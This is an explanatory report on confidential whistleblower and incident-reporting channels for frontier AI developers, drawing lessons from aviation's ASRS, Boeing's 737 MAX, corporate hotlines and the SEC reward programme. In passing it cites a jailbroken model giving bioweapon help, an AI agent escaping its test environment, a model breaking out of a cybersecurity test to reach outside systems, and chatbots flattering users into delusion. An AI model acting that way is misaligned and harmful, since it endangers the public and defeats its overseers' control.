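# Confidential channels for reporting misconduct and incidents at frontier AI developers

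## What a reporting channel is and what stands in its way at AI companies

A reporting channel is a way for someone inside an organisation to tell a person who can act that the organisation is hiding a danger or breaking a rule. Employees with something to report at a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) are often badly placed to use one. Suppose an employee who tests models before release finds that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. Nobody outside the company has seen her results, and she has signed an agreement not to reveal them. There is no victim yet, and she may not be able to identify a law the company has broken.

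This example is based on *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. California's general whistleblower statute protects people who report violations of law, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. California has since passed an AI law, SB 53, that protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but the tester's contract, her pay and the secrecy of her evidence still make it hard for her to report.

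Outsiders have few other ways to learn what she knows. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, that most public information about how developers work was released by the developers themselves, by choice or under a rule. Ganz and Koch argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that employees are much better able than regulators to detect the risks. Citing Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they credit whistleblower protections with surfacing 40% of fraud in other industries, against 16.5% for internal audits. Koch runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, so the guide is advocacy as well as analysis. The comparison is also weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because fraud breaks a law and leaves a gap in the accounts, and the tester's discovery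 may do neither.

### Reporting lines, mandatory notices and access to records

An employee can get the information out herself through a reporting line. Her report is confidential if the recipient knows who she is and promises not to reveal her name, and anonymous if the recipient does not know who she is. The recipient can easily ask a confidential reporter follow-up questions. An anonymous reporter does not have to trust anyone to keep her name secret, but in a team of six, the contents of her report may still identify her.

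An internal channel is one that the company or its contractor runs. Microsoft says employees can raise concerns about AI governance through its existing channels, with "the option for anonymity" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). An external channel leads to a public authority. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, takes anonymous tips from people who have a lawyer, according to Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for potential whistleblowers. Some employees turn first to an intermediary, which is independent of both the company and public authorities. It advises people who report concerns, or holds their reports and passes them on.

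A mandatory notice is a report about a danger or incident that the law requires the company itself to make. Carmakers in the United States must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about safety defects. SB 53 requires AI developers to report certain serious events, called critical safety incidents, to the state of California. A voluntary promise to share information is weaker. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under such a regime, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest.

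Access to records is the legal power of an authority, court, worker or litigant to obtain a company's internal documents. In an American lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant papers and emails through a procedure called discovery. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer their questions. Koch and his co-authors cite a complaint that OpenAI refused to answer members who asked about further incidents in 2026.

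These instruments differ in who starts the disclosure and who can stop it. An employee starts a report, but her contract or fear for her job can stop her, and in an internal channel a manager can ignore the report. A mandatory notice does not require an employee's courage, but it depends on the company, which can fail to look for the event, decide that it falls below the threshold, or keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting in other fields, such as reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. With access to records, someone outside the company starts the process, and the company can contest and delay a valid demand but cannot lawfully ignore it. However, the outsider must already suspect enough to ask, and the company cannot hand over a test result that nobody wrote down.

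Employee reports, powers to demand documents, and duties to report incidents also depend on one another. An employee's report can tell an authority which documents to demand, and the authority can then use them to check whether the report was right. If the law requires a company to report an incident, hiding it is a violation, so a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking then protects an employee who reveals the concealment.

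### Contracts, trade secrets and retaliation

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal the company's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI put both into its exit papers, with departing employees' vested equity at stake, until the practice became public in 2024.

Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain were protesting against a lifetime non-disparagement clause in the autumn of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. British law also voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. One employee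 doubted that the clause was enforceable but still feared that it would silence colleagues. That fear seems well founded. LawAI notes that NDAs in the United States can have the same effect even though courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, because employees cannot know beforehand what a court would do and few want to find out at their own expense.

Trade secret law applies even without a contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, which could describe much of what a frontier developer knows about its models. US federal law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Katyal saw whistleblowing as a possible answer to the secrecy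 that trade secret and copyright law allow around AI systems. But the tester in the opening example may not suspect a violation, in which case the immunity would not apply.

There are decent reasons for keeping legal protection narrow. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could acquire a competitor's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one employee who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Both objections apply to unrestricted disclosure, but they have much less force against a confidential report to an office that can keep a secret. LawAI suggests limiting protection to such reports if developers fear for their trade secrets.

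Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, harassment, blacklisting, or loss of pay or equity because of a report. Equity matters more at AI companies than in most industries. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it from equity. On those figures, an engineer receives roughly $245,000 to $320,000 a year as a stake in the company she would be reporting. A foreign employee who is dismissed may also lose the right to stay in the country if her visa depends on the job, which would make it much harder to contest the dismissal.

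Even when retaliation is illegal, an employer and a dismissed employee can disagree about the motive for the dismissal. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, it said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of the researchers said all three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The two public statements are not enough to establish which account is correct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that almost no one can prove an earlier dismissal at OpenAI was retaliation, and that colleagues still at the company draw their own conclusion.

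### Diffuse harm

Diffuse harm is harder to trace than a plane crash or a theft because it spreads over many people or arrives late, so no single case shows its cause. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of chatbots that agree too readily with users, reinforce their delusions and so can contribute to mental health crises. Any one crisis could have other causes, such as an earlier illness or a bereavement. A pattern across millions of conversations would be far better evidence, but the people who could see it work for the company that holds the logs.

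Bias in hiring software is similarly spread across many people, and each applicant sees only one rejection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticises SB 53 for leaving out harms of this kind. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Harm that affects people one at a time in separate incidents therefore doesn't qualify, even if its total is many times higher.

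Some American statutes set a broader standard, protecting warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues think this wording suits the uncertain risks of frontier AI well, and they note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government might build advanced AI safely, argues that an employee may struggle to prove that a danger is substantial and specific, because experts disagree about the nature and timing of the risks.

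Both views may be right about different reports. A test in which a model helps with a weapon is fairly specific. A suspicion that a product is slowly making some of its users ill is much harder to fit under the phrase. *Safety Features* mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. That would address uncertain timing, but not harms short of a catastrophe.

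### Misconduct and incidents

Misconduct is wrongdoing by a person, such as a manager who falsifies a safety test or misleads a regulator. An incident is a failure that may be nobody's fault, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) getting out of its test environment through a flaw that no one had noticed.

A misconduct channel is used to find out who is responsible for wrongdoing. Investigators need evidence against a particular person or company and treat the reporter as a witness, and the case may end in a fine or prosecution. An incident channel is used to find out what caused a problem. The person who knows most about the cause is often the one who made the mistake, so whoever runs the channel has to promise, within limits, that a report will not lead to punishment. Incident channels are most informative when investigators can compare many small reports,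 including reports of near misses, which are events that came close to an accident.

An engineer who can report her own error only to a fraud hotline will probably keep quiet, because she would be accusing herself. It is at least as bad to rely on a system that removes names and renounces punishment to handle a cover-up, since it can collect lessons about the cover-up but cannot do much to end it. Bommasani and colleagues find that incident reporting works best for risks that regulators and industry both want to reduce. A company that is concealing an incident does not currently share that interest.

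An AI agent's escape is an incident, and a later false statement to the authorities about it is misconduct. An employee may also foresee an escape before any incident or misconduct has occurred. Sayidali and colleagues imagine such an employee at OpenAI before July 2026, when one of the company's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether American law would have protected the employee for warning a government body.

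### Four questions for any channel

Bommasani and colleagues classify whistleblower laws by the people and disclosures they cover, and incident reporting systems by which events are reported, by whom and to whom. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws its cases from 15 industries and recommends, among other things, anonymity and protection for whistleblowers and a recipient with enough staff and money. Most of these points can be grouped under four questions.

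1. Who may report? Laws and company policies usually cover employees. Contractors, outside evaluators and former staff have less certain cover, although they may know as much. Safety researchers have a peculiar problem: finding dangers is their job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a researcher who reported one was merely doing it, and so has no claim to a whistleblower's protection.

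2. What is reportable? A channel may accept violations of law, dangers, incidents, or breaches of the company's own rules. A developer that releases a model without following its published safety policy may create a serious risk and still act lawfully.

3. What protects the reporter? Keeping her name secret can prevent retaliation. A legal ban mostly helps afterwards, through compensation or a return to the job, and it helps less if an NDA or a trade secret claim has already deterred her from reporting.

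4. Can the recipient verify the report and act on it? That takes technical knowledge, access to records, and the power to order a change. It also takes money: Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the US cybersecurity agency to administer and review compulsory reports of cyber incidents. A recipient who cannot obtain the company's test results has only the employee's word to set against the company's.

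## Aviation: NASA's confidential reports of near misses

Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It is run by NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, funds the system and has promised not to ask who the reporters are. ASRS is an external incident channel, although NASA also acts much like an intermediary between pilots and their regulator.

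### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, thought the captain should have seen from his chart that 1,800 feet was too low. It also said the FAA had contributed to the accident by being slow to resolve confusion over air traffic terminology, which the agency had known about for several years.

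Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to a new internal programme at United, and the company warned its other pilots. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an issue of NASA's ASRS newsletter CALLBACK, says the warning also reached the FAA, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says it stayed within the company. If the newsletter is right, the regulator knew of the danger, but there was still no routine way to warn pilots at TWA.

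The FAA set up its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or an accident. But the reports went to the FAA itself, and the form offered anonymity only "to the extent permitted by law".

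Reynard, a lawyer who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others in aviation distrusted this arrangement because an enforcement agency was collecting such sensitive material. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began work on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. Of the 108 replies, 70 described action under way.

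Reynard thinks a system like ASRS might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise that the reports themselves will not be used for enforcement. The aviation community was worried about who would read the reports, and had not specifically asked for the waiver.

### One report from filing to alert

In October 2025, a drone pilot on a search and rescue team flew a cargo drone in a demonstration at a conference. Back home, the pilot reread the team's flight authorisation and realised it covered only the team's own county. The pilot's account is the first of 50 in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), and it shows how NASA handles reports.

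A reporter fills in a form online or on paper, giving their name and contact details in a section called the identity strip. NASA stamps each report with the date of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name included in both cases. The drone flight was neither a crime nor an accident, so the report stayed in the system.

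While NASA still has the strip, an analyst can phone the reporter to ask questions. An analyst called the drone pilot, who had nothing to add. Reynard notes that the programme's mandate forbids analysts to contact anyone else to confirm or refute a report, and that the programme also lacks the resources to investigate.

NASA then de-identifies the report by deleting the names of people and companies and any other detail that could reveal who was involved. The published record of the drone flight places it near airport "ZZZ" on an unspecified morning in October. It keeps details that other operators could learn from, including the model of drone, the height of 70 feet and the pilot's explanation of the oversight.

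NASA then returns the stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy, so the confidential report becomes anonymous. The reporter can use the strip to prove that they filed. This procedure protects the reporter from leaks and from later demands for the files, but nobody can go back to the reporter with another question. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

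Finally, analysts code the report by type of event and likely causes, a colleague checks the coding, and the text enters a public database. NASA destroys the original. It keeps a brief classification of every report but selects only some for the full process. If a report points to a hazard that someone could remove, NASA also alerts whoever is responsible, such as the FAA or an airport. Urgent alerts go out before the process is finished but never include names. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert.

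### What the FAA waives

The FAA offers two separate protections. A federal regulation forbids it to use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in enforcement, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. However, the FAA may learn of the same violation some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then still open a case and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty (a fine) nor a suspension of her certificate if she meets all of these conditions in the FAA's current policy:

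- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in an earlier enforcement case during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she delivered or posted a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

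The waiver has limits. The finding of a violation stands, so she may be unable to use the waiver again for five years. The policy does not mention revocation, which is more serious than suspension. It also does not prevent her airline from disciplining her if it learns of the mistake, as far as her contract and other laws allow. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

The 1975 waiver protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. The FAA tightened the terms in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have immunity at all. Reynard believed the broader terms would eventually have caused both the waiver and the reporting programme to fail, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

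### What the reports have achieved

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976, according to CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The system's contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report at the upper estimate of 126,000 reports, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the US budget office. A service that had to verify its reports would cost far more.

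Some of the hazards are small and easily fixed. In 2023 NASA alerted Los Angeles International Airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that a painted "X" on closed pavement could be hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year concerned two charts that showed different directions for the holding pattern (the loop aircraft fly while waiting to land) at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. CALLBACK also credits reports with considerable input into the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

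Most alerts have no such documented result. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017), a set of slides by the programme's then director, lists 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 and 887 replies. In 21% of the replies, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 12% it had started to. Recipients disputed the facts in 21% of replies and said they had too little information to act on in 13%. They therefore reported completed action because of about 9% of all alerts sent. The true figure may be higher, since a recipient can fix a problem without replying and NASA cannot make recipients reply.

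The reports cannot show how dangerous flying is. They can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because ASRS does not keep reports of accidents. A near-miss rate is also hard to calculate, because it requires the total number of near misses and the number of flights, and ASRS has only the near misses that someone chose to report. NASA warns that the several thousand altitude deviations reported each year could be more than half of the true total or a small fraction of it. One region may seem to have more near collisions because its pilots know about the system and are more willing to use it. Pooled reports of medical harm have the same problem.

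Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. This 39% fall provides almost no evidence about whether the remaining flights were safer. The counts do set a minimum, since a hundred accurate reports of separate events mean at least a hundred events. NASA puts more weight on the written accounts, in which people explain what happened and why.

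### Programmes that the airline reads too

Most ASRS reports now arrive as copies from airlines' own reporting programmes, rather than directly from the person who made the mistake. NASA estimates that these copies made up about 85% of reports in 2025. The main model for the airline programmes is the Aviation Safety Action Program, which began at American Airlines in 1994 and had 262 participating operators by March 2025. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes the programme's purpose as encouraging employees of airlines, repair stations and similar companies to volunteer information about possible precursors to accidents.

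The airline, the FAA and normally the employees' union sign an agreement and each appoint a member to a review committee. The committee reads an employee's report and decides whether it qualifies. It excludes falsified reports and those involving intentional violations, deliberate disregard for safety, crimes or substance abuse. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee's certificate, and the committee may talk to the employee or recommend more training.

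This gives the committee some powers that NASA's analysts lack. It can discuss the event with people who know the airline's procedures, and the airline can change those procedures at once. The union has a seat, so the company is not the only judge of its employee, and the FAA hears about problems it might otherwise never discover. All three also have a reason to want problems like a tired crew or a badly written checklist fixed. But the committee is poorly suited to handle a report that the airline's management is falsifying maintenance records, because one of the three people reading it works for the airline.

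### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Some people at Boeing had known for years that the software could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the outcome as catastrophic. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA. Several Boeing employees who knew of it were authorised representatives, who check the company's compliance on the FAA's behalf.

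The FAA group responsible for pilot training also lacked information about a later change, which extended MCAS to work at lower speeds. In a January 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about this change. The group left MCAS out of its final training report, and U.S. airlines' manuals did not describe it. Other Boeing employees had told the part of the FAA that assessed whether the aircraft was airworthy. As with Flight 514, the information had reached someone in authority but not the people who most needed it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, so Boeing's admission does not settle how much he was to blame.

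The House committee also found evidence of pressure on staff. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme, warning that exhausted workers were making mistakes and recommending that production stop. The programme head had the power to act on the warning but decided not to, and production continued. Official investigators traced the crashes mainly to other causes, including the design of MCAS, so acting on Pierson's warning might not have prevented them.

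After the Lion Air crash, American pilots filed reports about the Boeing 737 MAX with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and one captain complained that the flight manual was inadequate. The pilots could report gaps in the manual, but they had no way of knowing what information Boeing had left out or why.

A Boeing engineer who did know could have written to NASA before the crash, because the rules let anyone report a potential danger. Her report might have done some good, since an alert can identify a type of aircraft even after NASA has removed the company's name. But NASA could not have asked Boeing for the simulator results, and Boeing could have answered the alert by disputing the facts. If she had alleged that colleagues were criminally deceiving the FAA, NASA would have had to pass her report to the Department of Justice with her name on it. Connell states that ASRS is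 not a "Whistleblowing Reporting System".

The waiver would not have helped the engineer either. It helps pilots who have made a mistake and fear the regulator, but she has made no mistake and fears her employer. The same is true of the AI tester in the opening example. Immunity encourages people to report their own errors, but to expose an employer's concealment, the reporter also needs protection from the employer, and the recipient of the report needs the power to obtain the test results.

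In December 2020, Congress expressly extended aviation's legal protection against retaliation to employees of aircraft manufacturers. The same law set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against its authorised representatives by reorganising how they were managed, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about their pay and the order of furloughs.

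## Corporate fraud: company hotlines and paid tips to the SEC

Companies listed on American stock exchanges, such as Boeing, must give their employees a way to complain anonymously about the company's accounts. Congress created this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In 2010 Congress added an external channel, through which the SEC pays people whose tips lead to large penalties.

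### Complaints to the audit committee

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, sent the company's chairman an unsigned letter about its accounting and then met him to explain it. Within days, an outside lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers from dismissal. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley gives people like Watkins an internal channel. It requires the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous complaints from employees. Many companies hire a contractor to run a telephone line and a website. An anonymous reporter can often log back in with a case number to answer follow-up questions, which a pilot cannot do once NASA has returned the identity strip.

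Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win back her job and lost pay.

The Act requires a channel only for complaints about accounting and auditing, though many companies' hotlines also take complaints about harassment or safety. It does not require the committee to tell the reporter or a regulator what it found, so the reporter may never learn whether anyone looked into her complaint.

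### What hotline records show

Insiders' tips expose a great deal of fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about the largest fraud each has recently investigated. In its 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, tips had exposed 43% of the frauds, about three times as many as internal audits had, and just over half of the tips came from employees. But the survey is about people who defraud their own employer, for instance by stealing inventory or inflating expenses. A company has more reason to listen to tips about these frauds, which cost it money, than to tips about misconduct that makes it money.

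The best evidence on hotlines comes from the companies' own records. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They could see how many reports each company received, how closely managers reviewed them and what the outcome was, but not names or full texts. They compared how actively companies used their hotlines with the companies' later legal troubles.

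Companies with busier hotlines tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. The two researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (a measure of how widely companies typically differ) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites the published study as linking greater hotline use to fewer and smaller government fines as well. The researchers found no sign that companies with active hotlines faced more reports to regulators.

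They think the hotlines help managers deal with problems early. They argue that if heavy hotline use mainly reflected serious problems at a company, it should predict more lawsuits, not fewer. That reasonably answers one alternative explanation, but another remains. Good managers may encourage employees to use the hotline and also avoid the conduct that leads to lawsuits, so the hotline itself might contribute very little. The data fit this explanation too. Companies that used their hotlines more were more profitable on average, while those with weaker governance or more signs of manipulated earnings used theirs less. To separate the effect of hotlines from that of good management, researchers would need something close to an experiment, such as a rule that required some companies, but not similar ones, to promote their hotlines.

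The findings do give a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as a success. In an article on the website of NAVEX, the hotline company that supplied the data, the researchers say many executive teams told compliance officers their goal was zero reports. An executive can reach that goal by not telling employees the hotline exists. NAVEX sells hotlines and so benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is still sound.

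### Wells Fargo's ethics line

The American bank Wells Fargo set such high sales targets that many of its branch staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices.

Former employees soon told CNN that the bank had also dismissed people for using its ethics line. Bill Bado, who worked in Pennsylvania, said he had called the line and emailed human resources in September 2013 about pressure to open unauthorised accounts. The bank dismissed him eight days after the email, citing lateness.

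Government investigators upheld some claims of retaliation. Wells Fargo dismissed a manager from the Los Angeles area in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud by two bankers to his superiors and the ethics line. Nearly seven years later, in April 2017, the Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million. The investigators concluded that his reports had contributed to his dismissal, a finding the bank disputed.

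In a report published the same month, lawyers for the bank's independent directors said they had found no pattern of retaliation against people who complained about sales practices, although they described their review of this question as limited. The two sets of findings are compatible because investigators established that the bank had retaliated in particular cases, but not that it routinely punished people for using the line.

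There is stronger evidence that people with the power to intervene did not act on what they knew. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, reviewed its own conduct in 2017 and found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive schemes. The examiners raised the complaints with the executive in charge but did not make the bank investigate the cause. The directors' lawyers reported that the board learned of the 5,300 dismissals only through the 2016 settlements. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases, and admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

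Customers were unlikely to expose the scheme themselves, because the harm was spread thinly among them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, counted about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised, only about 85,000 of which had incurred fees. Most victims had lost no money, and many had probably not noticed. Employees could see the pattern and did report it, so anyone judging Wells Fargo by its number of hotline reports in 2010 would have wrongly concluded that it listened to them.

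### How the SEC's programme works

Congress set up the SEC's reward programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An accountant who finds that her company has been inflating its revenue can file a tip online in her own name. The SEC must then keep her identity confidential, with exceptions such as court proceedings in which a defendant is entitled to the information. To stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award, she needs a lawyer to file for her. The lawyer checks her identity and her signed form, and passes on the SEC's questions. She must reveal her name to the SEC before it pays her.

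The whistleblower's information must be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. She must also volunteer it before the SEC asks her about the subject. SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. Unlike NASA, they can compel the company to produce documents and witnesses to testify, so a good tip may only need to show them what to demand. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to the staff, identified important witnesses and helped them prepare subpoenas.

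The accountant becomes eligible for an award if her tip leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. She has 90 days to apply after the SEC posts a notice of the case. An award must be between 10% and 30% of the money the authorities actually collect, so if they collect $10 million, she receives between $1 million and $3 million. The whistleblower who helped with the subpoenas won an award but received no payment, because the SEC had collected nothing by the time it issued its final order.

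When the maximum award would not exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes it will pay the full 30%. It can pay less if the reporter took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, it reduced four awards for participation and eight for delay. It can pay more if the reporter used the company's internal channel first, although this is not required. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by penalties, so they do not reduce what it returns to defrauded investors.

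### Tips and awards since 2023

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The 2024 tip count comes from the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the number of people who shared that year's awards comes from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the latest figures come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Recipients | SEC enforcement actions |
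|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | over $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Most of the rise in tips came from two people, who sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without their tips, the total was about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to another law firm, Carlton Fields. It then rose to about 15,000 in 2025.

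Very few tips end in an award. In 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and turned down 275. Some of those turned down had never given their information to the SEC, or had given it information that investigators did not use. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, Smoak (2026) thinks the SEC has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme. Enforcement actions have fallen 56% since 2023, and because awards often come years after a tip, this may reduce awards for some time.

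Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' warning that repeated denials will make people less willing to come forward. Tips barely fell in 2026, the year after awards dropped to $60 million, but one year is too short to dismiss the warning, and the total number of tips doesn't show whether the best-informed insiders stayed away.

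### Agreements that impede reports

A reward does little to encourage an employee who thinks her contract forbids her to claim it. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. When KBR investigated suspected misconduct, it had some witnesses sign a statement saying that they could be disciplined, or even dismissed, if they discussed the interview without permission from its legal department. The SEC considered the threat itself a violation, although it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting and no attempt by KBR to enforce it. KBR paid $130,000 and added to the statement that employees did not need permission to report to the authorities.

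This approach addresses the problem of employees obeying clauses that a court might never enforce. It also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company that paid $225,000 in 2023 over exit agreements requiring departing employees to give up any SEC award. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements relied on the same rule.

The rule's strength, however, depends on the SEC's interest in enforcing it. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the SEC has given such cases less emphasis under the current administration. The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so it would not help an AI tester who wanted to show her results to a public health agency.

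### Digital Realty v. Somers

Paul Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty, a listed property company that owns data centres. He said the company dismissed him soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which has its own ban on retaliation.

The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in February 2018. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and the Court held that the Act protects only whistleblowers who meet this definition. SEC rules had interpreted the Act as also protecting people who reported only to their employer, but the Court found the definition too clear to allow that.

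An employee fired for reporting misconduct has stronger remedies under Dodd-Frank than under Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank lets her sue directly in federal court, generally within six years, and recover twice her lost pay. Sarbanes-Oxley requires her to file first with the Department of Labor within 180 days, and it does not double her lost pay. If she tells her manager and is fired before she writes to the SEC, Dodd-Frank does not protect her against that dismissal.

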